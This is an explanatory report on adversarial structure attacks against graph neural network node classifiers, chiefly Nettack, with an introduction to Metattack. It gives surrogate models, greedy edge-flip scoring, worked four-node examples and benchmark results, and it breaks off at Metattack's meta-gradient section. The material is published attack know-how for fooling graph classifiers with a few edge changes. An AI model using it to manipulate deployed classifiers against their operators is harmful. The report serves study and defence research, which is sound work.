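# Nettack and Metattack: structure attacks on graph neural networks, and how spectral objectives compare

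## How graph neural networks classify nodes and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes each node's output from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. People use GNNs on social networks, maps of protein interactions and collections of papers that cite one another. A common task is node classification, in which the model is given a graph and the classes of a few of its nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. GNNs do this well because they use the edges as well as the node features, but this also means that an attacker who adds or removes a few edges may be able to change the predictions. A structure attack changes edges and leaves node features alone. Each change is called an edge flip, which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one.

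Nettack, from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), tries to change the prediction for one chosen node and can also alter node features. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Both look for edge flips that raise a classifier's error. SPAC, from Lin, Blaser and Wang's *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2022), instead looks for the flips that move the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the graph as far as possible, and it can run without a classifier.

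### Classifying papers by their citations

The usual test case is Cora, a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven topics. Each paper has 1,433 features that record its words. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per topic (140 in all, about 5% of the graph) and measured accuracy on 1,000 others. The Nettack and Metattack experiments use a different graph, Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, so results "on Cora" from different studies don't always describe the same data.

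Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Kipf and Welling treat citations as having no direction, so A is symmetric, and adding or removing an edge changes two entries. The feature matrix X has a row for every node and a column for every feature. The degree matrix D has each node's degree, the number of its edges, on its diagonal.

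Links help classify nodes because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. For example, papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), now the standard victim model in research on these attacks, reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora, while a comparable network without access to the links reached 55.1%. On Pubmed, another citation network, the gap was much smaller, 79.0% against 71.4%.

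The two-layer GCN computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ ), with Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) and Ã = A + I.

Adding the identity matrix I gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own features count along with its neighbours'. D̃ is the degree matrix after that addition. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. Neighbour j contributes to node i with weight 1/√((d_i+1)(d_j+1)), so a neighbour with more edges counts for less. The weight matrix W₁ then turns each node's 1,433 averaged features into a short list of hidden numbers (16 in the original experiments), and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second layer averages over neighbours again, W₂ produces one score per topic, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ until the labelled papers get high probability for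 their true topics.

Each layer extends the averaging by one link, so a two-layer GCN classifies a paper using everything within two links of it. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) still uses two layers in its experiments, because further layers average the nodes until they become hard to tell apart.

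Adding an edge between i and j raises the degrees of both nodes, and the degree terms then lower the weight of every other edge at i and at j. An attacker who adds a false neighbour therefore also reduces the influence of the true ones.

### Why the test nodes are present during training

The training loss counts errors on only the 140 labelled papers, but the model computes their scores using Â, which covers all 2,708 papers. If an unlabelled paper is within two links of a labelled one, its words enter the labelled paper's scores and so influence the weights. This setting is called transductive because the test nodes, with their features and edges, are present during training and only their labels are missing. In the inductive setting, test cases never appear in training. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, give the example of sorting drug molecules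 by function, where each molecule is a separate graph.

The setting bears on when an attack happens. An evasion attack changes the input of a model already trained. A poisoning attack changes the data a model will be trained on. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, write both as one problem. The attacker looks for a changed graph Ĝ, within the permitted changes, that minimises

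L_atk( f_θ*(Ĝ) ), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train( f_θ(G′) ).

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, L_train is its training loss, and L_atk is a loss that falls as the model's predictions get worse. If G′ is the original graph G, the weights don't change and the attack is evasion. If G′ is the attacker's graph Ĝ, the model trains on it and the attack is poisoning. Poisoning is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another one, here the training of the model. It is harder to solve than evasion because every candidate flip in principle requires retraining the model.

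Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning is the natural case for node classification because the nodes that need predictions are already part of the graph the model trains on. Someone who attaches false citations to an unlabelled paper has therefore changed the training data. They consider an attack that assumes fixed weights unrealistic. Their argument assumes that the operator trains after the attack. An operator who trains once and then applies the same weights to a growing graph faces evasion instead. The Nettack and SPAC experiments both cover poisoning and evasion. The more recent *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) still concentrates on poisoning as the more damaging kind.

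### The linearised surrogate

An attacker who cannot inspect the victim can train a stand-in and attack that. Such a stand-in is a surrogate model. Nettack and Metattack share the same one, which Zügner and colleagues get from the GCN in two steps. They first remove the ReLU, which leaves

softmax( Â Â X W₁ W₂ ).

Nothing now stands between W₁ and W₂, and both are free parameters, so a single matrix W can replace their product:

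Z′ = softmax( Â² X W ).

Nettack also drops the softmax. At each node, the log-probabilities differ from the scores Â²XW by the same amount for every class, so the scores alone give the differences between classes. Metattack keeps the softmax.

The surrogate drops the ReLU, so the weights of the two layers merge into a single matrix W. In a real GCN, the effect of one neighbour can depend on the others, because their sum determines which hidden values the ReLU sets to zero. In the surrogate, contributions add up, and node j's fixed vector of class scores, row j of XW, enters node i's scores with weight [Â²]_ij. The surrogate keeps the two-step averaging and the degree terms, which are the parts an edge flip acts on. It is convenient for structure attacks because, with W held fixed, XW is constant and a flip changes only Â².

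*Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested the surrogate's linear formula as a classifier in its own right. On citation and social networks, it performed about as well as the GCN and trained much faster, which fits the paper's hypothesis that most of a GCN's benefit comes from local averaging. This is decent evidence that the surrogate stands in well for a GCN on graphs of this type, but weaker evidence that it does so for victim models that weight their neighbours differently.

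The running example is a four-node path, 1-2-3-4, which is small enough to work out by hand. Nodes 1 and 2 are in class A, and nodes 3 and 4 are in class B. Two of the three edges join nodes of the same class, so the graph shows some homophily. There are six possible flips, one for each pair of nodes: removing 1-2, 2-3 or 3-4, or adding 1-3, 2-4 or 1-4. Cora, for comparison, has about 3.67 million pairs.

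Suppose each node's features point to its true class, so that its row of XW is 1 for that class and 0 for the other. Counting self-loops, the degrees are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and the row of Â² for node 2 comes to

0.340, 0.389, 0.222, 0.136.

Node 2's score for class A, 0.729, comes from nodes 1 and 2, and its score for class B, 0.358, comes from nodes 3 and 4. A node's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and a node with a negative margin is misclassified. Node 2's margin is 0.371. Node 1 is further from the border between the classes and has a margin of 0.621. By symmetry, node 3 has the same margin as node 2 and node 4 the same as node 1, so the surrogate classifies all four nodes correctly. Adding edge 2-4 causes the dilution described above. It raises node 2's degree from 3 to 4, which lowers the weight of the untouched edge 1-2 in Â from 0.408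 to 0.354.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Nettack is a targeted attack, meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, while Metattack is a global attack, meant to lower accuracy over all unlabelled nodes. The success of a global attack is usually measured by the misclassification rate, the share of unlabelled or test nodes that get the wrong class. In both kinds of attack, the attacker has a budget Δ, the largest number of changes allowed.

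Jin and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge into three levels:

- White-box: the attacker knows the victim model fully, including its parameters, as well as the data and labels.
- Grey-box: the attacker knows the data, including the training labels, but not the model. Training a surrogate is the obvious move.
- Black-box: the attacker knows neither the model's parameters nor its gradients, and lacks the training labels too. What remains is the graph, the features and whatever the victim returns to queries.

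The boundaries differ between papers, especially for the black-box setting. Dai and colleagues divide it by whether the attacker receives confidence scores or only labels, and by whether the attacker can query every sample or only some. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) uses a definition that allows no queries, and notes that the definition varies considerably across the literature.

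Papers use these terms inconsistently, and Nettack has been called all three. By default, its attacker has the whole graph, the features and the training labels, and trains the surrogate on them without access to the victim. Metattack's attacker has the same data as the victim but, as Zügner and Günnemann write, "no knowledge about the classification model and its trained weights". Both papers also test attackers who have only part of the graph. These attacks are grey-box by the definitions above, and both Jin and colleagues and Mafi and colleagues (2026) classify them that way. *TrustGLM* (2025), a robustness study of language models that work on graphs, also calls Nettack grey-box.

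Lin and colleagues classify both Nettack and Metattack as white-box. They separate attacks that follow gradients on the adjacency matrix from attacks that have no gradients from the victim model and use a proxy such as its output scores. Metattack counts as white-box because it follows gradients, although these come from a surrogate model that the attacker built. Nettack fits the description less well, because it also relies on a surrogate but doesn't follow gradients. Zügner and colleagues compute the exact change in the surrogate's loss for each candidate edge, because gradients are a poor guide when the matrix entries can only be 0 or 1.

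*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same facts but gives Nettack's attacker the opposite label, black-box. The survey has only two categories and counts any attacker without the model's parameters as black-box.

Nettack and Metattack are white-box towards the surrogate and grey-box towards the victim, which explains most of the confusion over the labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) points out that an attack without access to the victim becomes a white-box attack once the attacker has a surrogate and the changes transfer from it to other models. This report calls both attacks grey-box from here on, because the victim is the model that matters for security.

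This affects how to read the SPAC results. Lin and colleagues use "white-box" both for attacks that differentiate the victim model itself and for Metattack, which needs only a surrogate. These attacks all have a classification loss in their objective. SPAC on its own has none, and it can fairly be called "black-box" because it needs only the graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its proposed defence against grey-box global poisoning, the common choice, and separately against an adaptive attacker who is white-box in the strict sense, knowing every detail of the defender's model.

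### A graph as a set of frequencies

SPAC's objective needs one more piece of mathematics. The normalised Laplacian of a graph is the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

here without self-loops. An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per node, that multiplication by L only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A graph with N nodes has N such pairs. The eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2, and the smallest is always 0. The sorted list of them is the graph's spectrum.

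The eigenvalue of a unit-length eigenvector u equals the sum over all edges i-j of (u_i/√d_i − u_j/√d_j)², so it measures how sharply u changes across edges. The eigenvector has low frequency if neighbours hold similar values after the correction for degree, which makes the sum small, and high frequency if their values differ sharply. Any assignment of numbers to nodes, such as one column of X, is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors, much as a sound is a mixture of tones.

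The four-node path has the spectrum 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2, with these eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.41 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −0.41 |

At eigenvalue 0 the eigenvector's entries are proportional to the square roots of the degrees and don't distinguish the classes. At 0.5 the entries change sign once, in the middle of the path, which separates class A from class B. At 2 they change sign across every edge. Larger graphs behave similarly when their classes form clusters. Using only the low-frequency eigenvectors of the Karate club graph, a small social network, Lin and colleagues recovered mainly the links inside the clusters. The high-frequency eigenvectors recovered the links between clusters.

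In these terms the surrogate is a filter. Wu and colleagues show that multiplying by Â² scales each component by (1 − λ̃)², where λ̃ is its eigenvalue in the Laplacian of the graph with self-loops. The self-loops compress the spectrum. On Cora the largest eigenvalue drops from 2 to about 1.5, and on the path the spectrum becomes 0, 0.27, 0.83, 1.23. The filter then multiplies the path's four components by 1, 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05. Low frequencies pass and high ones almost vanish, so neighbours end up with similar scores, which helps classification under homophily. Without self-loops, the component at eigenvalue 2 would get the factor (1 − 2)² = 1 and pass at full strength.

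An edge flip changes the eigenvalues, and so changes how strongly the filter passes each component. Lin and colleagues base SPAC on this, using the Laplacian without self-loops to approximate the shift. The flip also changes the eigenvectors, which determine which nodes each component distinguishes. Different graphs can even have the same eigenvalues. A large shift in the eigenvalues therefore doesn't guarantee wrong labels, and a flip that barely changes them can still change a node's predicted class.

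## Nettack: changing the prediction for one node

Nettack works on one target node, written v₀, which has some class c_old before the attack. This can be the node's true class or the class a model predicts for it on the clean graph. The attacker looks for a changed graph on which a freshly trained model puts some other class as far ahead of c_old as possible. Zügner and colleagues write this as choosing A′ and X′ to maximise

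max over c ≠ c_old of ( ln Z*(v₀, c) − ln Z*(v₀, c_old) ),

where Z* = f_θ*(A′, X′) and θ* = argmin_θ L_train(θ; A′, X′).

Z* holds the victim model's class probabilities after training on the changed graph. The attack can cause any wrong prediction, so the maximum is over all wrong classes. This is the bilevel poisoning problem with a particular attack loss.

The budget Δ limits the total number of edge flips and feature changes. Every change must involve at least one attacker node (a node the attacker controls) and must pass two tests meant to keep the changes inconspicuous, one on node degrees and one on features.

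Trying every option is infeasible even for a small attack. In a graph the size of Cora-ML, an attacker who can flip only edges at the target node has 2,809 possible flips and more than 10¹⁵ ways to choose five of them. Each set of five would need its own training run.

### From the full problem to the surrogate loss

Zügner and colleagues make the problem tractable by replacing the victim with the linear surrogate and training the surrogate only once, on the clean graph. The weights W then stay fixed throughout the search, which removes the inner training problem. In their 2019 summary of the work, they acknowledge that this makes the problem easier and justify it by the damage the attack still does.

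Nettack's search is an evasion attack on the surrogate. Poisoning happens afterwards, when the victim trains on the modified graph. The search does not account for how that training might adapt to the changes, so experiments have to test whether the damage survives training.

The softmax can be dropped as well, because its log subtracts the same amount from all of a node's scores and the objective only uses the difference between two of them. On the four-node path, node 1 has a score of 0.757 for class A and 0.136 for class B. The corresponding log-probabilities are −0.430 and −1.051, and the difference is 0.621 for both pairs.

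What remains is the surrogate loss:

L_s(A, X; W, v₀) = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]_(v₀,c) − [Â²XW]_(v₀,c_old).

If c_old is the correct class, this loss is the surrogate's margin for the node with the sign reversed, so a positive loss means that the surrogate misclassifies the node. The search keeps increasing the loss past zero until the budget runs out. This makes sense because the victim is a different model, and it might still classify the node correctly if the surrogate gets it only slightly wrong.

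### The greedy search

Maximising L_s exactly is still intractable, since the changes are discrete and interact with each other. Nettack therefore makes one change at a time:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep W.
2. List the permitted edge flips, which are those that touch an attacker node and pass the degree test.
3. For each flip on the list, compute the surrogate loss that the graph would have after it, and keep the best flip.
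4. Do the same for the permitted feature changes.
5. Carry out whichever of the two raises the loss more.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated graph until the attacker has spent the budget.

A pure structure attack skips step 4. The order of changes matters because each round scores the candidates on the current graph, so a flip that was useless in one round can be the best in the next. The method is greedy, so it takes the best flip in each round even when a weaker one would lead to a better pair. Zügner and colleagues offer no guarantee that the final set of changes is the best one.

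Nettack's attacks are either direct or influencer attacks, depending on which nodes are attacker nodes. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, so every flip adds or removes one of its edges. In an influencer attack, the target isn't an attacker node, so the attacker has to act through other nodes. On a social network, buying followers for an account would be a direct attack, while hijacking its friends' accounts would be an influencer attack. Influencer attacks can work because the target's scores also depend on its neighbours' neighbours.

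The formal constraint requires that one end of each flipped edge be an attacker node, which would allow an influencer to cut its own edge to the target. GreatX, a software library that reimplements the attack, rules this out by considering only edges from an influencer to nodes other than the target.

### Scoring an edge flip exactly

To choose an edge, Nettack computes the surrogate loss after each candidate flip and never differentiates with respect to A. Many papers still classify it as a gradient-based attack, including *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own breakdown of Nettack's running time, however, correctly describes the attack as finding the best edge by the surrogate loss of all potential edges.

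This is affordable because so little has to change. With W fixed, a flip changes only Â², and the target's scores depend only on row v₀ of it, so scoring a flip comes down to updating that one row. Theorem 5.1 in the Nettack paper does this without recomputing the matrix. Let d_u be the degree of node u including its self-loop, a_uv an entry of A, and ã_uv an entry of A + I. Primes mark the values after the flip of an edge between m and n. Then

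[Â′²]_uv = 1/√(d′_u d′_v) · ( √(d_u d_v) [Â²]_uv − ã_uv/d_u − a_uv/d_v + ã′_uv/d′_u + a′_uv/d′_v − a_um a_mv/d_m + a′_um a′_mv/d′_m − a_un a_nv/d_n + a′_un a′_nv/d′_n ).

An entry of Â² sums the weights of all two-step routes from u to v, where staying at a node counts as a step because of the self-loops. A route through node k has weight 1/d_k, and all routes share the factor 1/√(d_u d_v). Flipping m-n changes only that edge and the degrees of m and n, so routes through any other node keep their weight. The formula removes the shared factor, replaces the old weights of the routes that the flip could affect with the new ones, and restores the shared factor with the new degrees.

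Take the path again and add edge 1-4. The old entry of Â² from node 1 to node 4 is 0, because the two are three links apart. The flip creates two routes: wait at 1 and cross, or cross and wait at 4. Both nodes now have degree 3 with the self-loop, so each route contributes 1/3, and dividing the sum by √(3·3) gives 0.222. The entry from node 1 to its true neighbour, node 2, drops from 0.340 to 0.222, since node 1 now spreads its weight over more neighbours. The whole row goes from

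0.417, 0.340, 0.136, 0

to

0.333, 0.222, 0.222, 0.222.

Each entry takes a constant amount of arithmetic to update. To score one flip, the attacker must update every entry of the row that can be nonzero, one for each node within two links of the target. In a sparse graph, these are a small fraction of all nodes.

Feature changes are the one place where Nettack does use a gradient. Fix the wrong class c that currently has the highest score. The derivative of the loss with respect to feature i of node u is

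Υ_ui = [Â²]_(v₀,u) · ( W_(i,c) − W_(i,c_old) ).

The loss is linear in the features, so the right-hand side doesn't contain X. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 therefore changes the gap between the two classes by exactly Υ_ui, and switching it from 1 to 0 changes it by exactly −Υ_ui. The attacker picks the feature with the largest absolute gradient among those where the switch would increase the loss. The score is inexact only if a third class overtakes c after the change, and then the true loss is higher than the score.

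Edges don't have this property, because an entry of A appears both in the degrees, which are under square roots, and in the product of Â with itself.

### The attack on the four-node path

In this example, node 1 is the target of a direct attack that may only change edges. A node's score is its class A entry in XW minus its class B entry. Nodes 1 and 2 have a score of +1 and nodes 3 and 4 a score of −1, which gives the score vector c = (+1, +1, −1, −1). The target's margin is the first entry of Â²c, which is 0.621 on the clean path. The attack's goal is to make this margin as low as possible.

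Node 1 has three possible flips. The table gives the margin after each, first on the clean path and then on the graph that already has edge 1-4.

| Flip | Margin, first round | Margin, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1-4 | 0.111 (chosen) | already made |
| Add 1-3 | 0.244 | 0.000 |
| Remove 1-2 | 1.000 | −0.060 (chosen) |
| Remove 1-4 | no such edge | 0.621 |

In the first round, removing 1-2, node 1's only edge, is the worst choice. Node 1 would keep only its own features, which point to class A, so its margin would rise to 1. (GreatX excludes flips that would leave a node without edges.) Adding 1-4 works much better and cuts the margin to 0.111, though the surrogate still classifies node 1 correctly. In the second round, node 1 has another neighbour, and removing 1-2 is now the best move. The margin falls to −0.060, and the surrogate puts node 1 in class B.

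Node 4 is a better false neighbour than node 3, although both belong to class B. Node 3 has more edges, so its link to node 1 would get a lower weight, 0.289 against 0.333. Node 3 is also connected to node 2, which weakens the signal it passes on. After one round of averaging on the changed graph, node 3 would have a score of only −0.026 as the new neighbour, compared with −0.333 for node 4. *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect attacks on graphs, also predicts from Nettack's objective that the attack tends to connect the target to new neighbours of low degree.

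The experiments below use a budget of the target's degree plus two, which would be three flips in this example. The third flip adds edge 1-3 and brings the margin to −0.163. The greedy choice is optimal here at every budget from one to three, but I wouldn't expect that in general.

An influencer attack on node 1 fails. The attacker may flip any edge among nodes 2, 3 and 4 but none at node 1. The strongest attack adds 2-4 and removes 3-4, which makes node 2 the centre of a star with two class B neighbours, but this only lowers node 1's margin to 0.390. None of the eight possible graphs on nodes 2, 3 and 4 makes the margin negative, because node 1 always keeps its own features and its link to node 2.

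### Why the gradient can pick the wrong edge

A gradient attack treats each entry of A as a continuous variable, computes how fast the loss changes at the entry's current value, and extrapolates to a full flip. Dai and colleagues' GradArgmax, for example, greedily picks the edges whose gradients are largest in magnitude, and adds or deletes each one depending on the gradient's sign. According to *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), its node-classification form computes gradients only for existing edges, so it can only delete edges.

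Zügner and colleagues plot the surrogate loss as a single entry of A moves from 0 to 1, alongside the prediction from the gradient. The gradient is often a poor guide to the actual change, and in two of the cases they plot it has the wrong sign. This is worse than a wrong size because an attacker following the gradient would make a flip that helps the target or discard one that hurts it.

The path shows the milder error. In the first round, the gradient predicts that adding 1-4 will lower the margin by 1.191, when the true drop is 0.510. It still ranks that flip first, so no harm is done. In the second round the ranking itself goes wrong:

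| Flip | Change predicted by the gradient | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1-3 | −0.296 | −0.111 |
| Remove 1-2 | −0.148 | −0.171 |

A gradient attacker would add edge 1-3 and end with a margin of 0, a tie between the classes. Exact scoring removes 1-2 instead and gets the node misclassified with the same budget of two flips. The gradient overestimates the effect of adding 1-3 because it extrapolates the initial slope over the whole change. As the weight w of that edge goes from 0 to 1, the margin is ((1 − w)/(3 + w))², which falls steeply at first and is flat by the time w reaches 1.

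Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, identify the same problem in earlier attacks on the whole graph, which assume the gradient stays constant while an edge flips. They instead compute the gradient at several intermediate edge values and average the results. If the weights stay fixed, the average over the full interval equals the true change in loss, so finer sampling gets closer to what Nettack computes in a single step. Sampling every pair of nodes would take too much computation, so they first use the ordinary gradient to shortlist candidates. Shortlisting brings back some of the original error, but the method doesn't need a closed formula like Theorem 5.1.

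### What the attack achieved on trained models

Besides Cora-ML, Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 papers and 3,757 links, and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. They labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, and repeated the experiments over five random splits.

In each split, Zügner et al. trained the surrogate and selected 40 target nodes that it classified correctly: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. After each attack, they trained each victim model from scratch on the changed graph ten times and counted how often it still classified the target correctly.

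The Nettack paper used two baselines. The gradient baseline adapts the fast gradient sign method from image attacks, using the gradient to choose direct changes to the target. The random baseline only adds edges, connecting the target to random nodes of other classes. Because it avoids the target's own class, it is much better than choosing nodes without regard to class.

The victim models were the GCN, Column Network (another graph model that passes information between neighbours) and DeepWalk. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from the graph's edges alone, and a simple classifier then predicts the node's class from that representation. The attack on DeepWalk therefore changed only edges, not features. The table gives the share of targets that each victim model classified correctly after retraining, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

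| Attack | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, Column Network | Cora-ML, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient baseline | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

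The clean figures for Column Network and DeepWalk on Cora-ML come from the conference poster by Zügner and colleagues. The 2018 paper has them swapped, but the 2019 summary matches the poster.

The direct attack still works after the model is retrained. On Cora-ML, the GCN's accuracy on the targets falls from 0.90 to 0.01, although the search did not account for how the weights would change. The attack also transfers to DeepWalk, which has no graph convolutions. Column Network holds up best, but its accuracy still falls from 0.82 to 0.17.

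The random baseline shows how much the choice of edges matters. It has the same budget as Nettack and connects the target to nodes from other classes. On Cora-ML, the model still classifies 61% of the targets correctly after the random attack, compared with 1% after Nettack.

The evidence for exact scoring over gradients is more mixed. On Cora-ML with a GCN, the difference is only 0.01 to 0.03. On PolBlogs it is 0.06 to 0.41, and the gradient baseline does worse than random edges. PolBlogs has an average degree of about 27, against under 6 for Cora-ML, so the budgets are much larger and a gradient attacker has more rounds in which to make mistakes. This may explain the larger difference, but the experiments don't separate the effect of the scoring from the other differences between the graphs.

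Influencer attacks are much weaker. With five random neighbours of the target as attackers, accuracy on Cora-ML falls only to 0.67, or 0.64 in the 2019 summary, which is less damage than the random baseline does with direct access. On PolBlogs the attack has almost no effect. The four-node path fits this pattern, because an attacker who can't change the target's edges can only dilute the information its true neighbours pass on.

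On Cora-ML, Zügner and colleagues also found that changing edges affected the surrogate loss more than changing features did, and that changing both affected it most. Attacks that changed both needed only about three changes on average to flip the surrogate's prediction for a target node.

Most attackers don't have the whole graph, so Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with part of Cora-ML hidden. They revealed between 10% and 100% of the graph, starting from the target's neighbours and moving outwards. They trained the surrogate on the visible part only, made the changes there, copied them into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still did serious damage with 10% of the graph, though it needed more changes than with the whole graph. The influencer attack needed about 75% of the graph and many more changes. The direct attack probably needs so little of the graph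 because the target's scores depend only on nodes within two links, which are revealed first. The attacker mostly loses training data for W and candidates for false neighbours.

### Degree, and the generous budget

Zügner and colleagues also broke the direct attack down by the target's degree:

| Target's degree | Correct on clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
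| 6–10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11–20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21–100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* concludes that high-degree nodes are slightly harder to attack. How much harder depends heavily on the budget, which is the target's degree plus two, so a node with 100 edges gets 102 flips. That is enough to delete every edge the target has and add two false ones, or to add more false neighbours than it has true ones.

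Ngo and colleagues instead gave every target the same budget, from one to five edge flips, and found that attacks succeeded less often on nodes with more edges. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks, including Nettack, misclassified 88% of nodes with one edge, 61% of nodes with five and 6% of nodes with 14. Across seven attacks and three citation graphs, the misclassification rate for high-degree targets was between 5% and 28%, even though the victim models had no defence.

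They also criticise the choice of 40 targets, which many later papers have copied. Selecting by margin and at random yields few nodes of high degree. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including ten of the highest degree and ten of the lowest, and found that selecting by degree lowered the measured success of attacks by 9.8 percentage points on average. Another complaint is that the original results are hard to reproduce because they came without standard deviations or published splits.

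Nettack still does well in their benchmark, at least on graphs with homophily. They tuned the victim and surrogate models properly and compared seven attacks against four undefended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Averaged over budgets of one to five flips, Nettack had the best rank under poisoning, 1.65, ahead of a fast gradient attack (FGA) at 3.23. With one flip, it misclassified 32.5% of targets under poisoning and 27.8% under evasion. The attack therefore seems to remain effective when the victim retrains, even though its search keeps the weights fixed.

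With one flip and a GCN victim, the gap between exact and gradient scoring is again small. Under poisoning, Nettack caused the GCN to misclassify 33.5% of the Cora targets, and FGA 30.0%. On PubMed, FGA was slightly ahead, with 35.3% to Nettack's 34.1%.

The results are very different on Squirrel and Chameleon, two networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages mostly belong to different classes. One flip by Nettack fooled a retrained GCN on 2.8% and 7.9% of the targets, compared with 63.9% and 66.4% for FGA. Nettack ranked second worst of the seven attacks on these graphs. Exact scoring therefore doesn't make up for a bad objective. The search finds the best flip for the surrogate, but that flip may be useless if the surrogate is a poor model of the victim on such a graph. Ngo and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, and it can't fully explain the gap, since FGA also relies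 on a surrogate.

### What the search costs

The running time of Nettack is

O( Δ · |𝒜| · ( N · th + D ) ),

where |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, th the number of nodes within two links of the target, and D the number of features. In each of the Δ rounds, each attacker node has up to N possible edges, and each of those requires an update of the target's two-link neighbourhood. Feature changes take constant time each. In the original experiments the time grew in proportion to the number of changes and the number of influencers, as the formula predicts.

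Nettack is fast for direct attacks on small graphs. Ngo and colleagues measured about 20 seconds to attack 50 targets on Cora with one flip each, and 63 seconds with five flips each. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, the same two runs took 7 minutes and 29 minutes. FGA took 14 seconds for the one-flip run on PubMed.

Nettack stops being practical on the next larger graph, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. A single flip for a single target took about 21 minutes there, and Nettack couldn't complete the full evaluation within the benchmark's limit of 120 hours. FGA failed because it needs the gradient for every entry of the adjacency matrix at once, which would take more than 100 GiB of memory on that graph. Nettack never stores this full gradient matrix, and on Cora it used 65 MB of GPU memory, compared with 331 MB for FGA.

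Later attacks keep Nettack's setting but reduce the search. Fasttack, which Jin and colleagues describe, is based on a statistical analysis of the changes Nettack makes. It ranks the possible changes by estimated impact and makes the highest-ranked ones. The extended journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), also reports patterns in Nettack's changes and presents them as a first step towards detecting attacks.

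*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* introduces SGA, which goes back to using gradients but computes them only on a small subgraph around the target. In the benchmark, SGA took about 18 seconds to attack 50 targets on PubMed, with either one or five flips per target. It was one of only three attacks to finish on the large citation graph, where a retrained GCN misclassified 59% of targets after five flips each.

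## Metattack: lowering accuracy across the whole graph

Metattack aims to increase errors across all the unlabelled nodes. Nettack doesn't suit this goal because it attacks a single node and keeps the model's weights fixed. An edge flip near a labelled node changes what the model learns, and the new weights apply to every node, including those far from the flip. To account for this, Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting like the learning rate that stays constant while the model trains. They then compute how the error after training would respond to a change in each entry of the matrix.

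### Two losses for the attacker

Metattack addresses the same bilevel poisoning problem as Nettack, but with one budget for the whole graph and an attack loss L_atk that covers many nodes. The changed graph may differ from the original by at most Δ edge flips, every node must keep at least one edge, and the graph must pass the same degree test as in Nettack. The training loss L_train is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which for each node is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its true class.

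The attacker wants more errors on the unlabelled nodes but doesn't have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes:

- Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, so L_atk = −L_train. A model that can't fit its own training nodes will probably do badly on the others too. The converse fails, because an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still generalise badly. Meta-Train has no way to look for damage of that kind.
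- Meta-Self raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, so L_atk = −L_self. To compute L_self, the attacker first trains the surrogate on the clean graph and takes its predictions as pseudo-labels.

In both variants the surrogate trains only on the true labels. Meta-Self uses the pseudo-labels to measure the damage after training.

### Differentiating through the training steps

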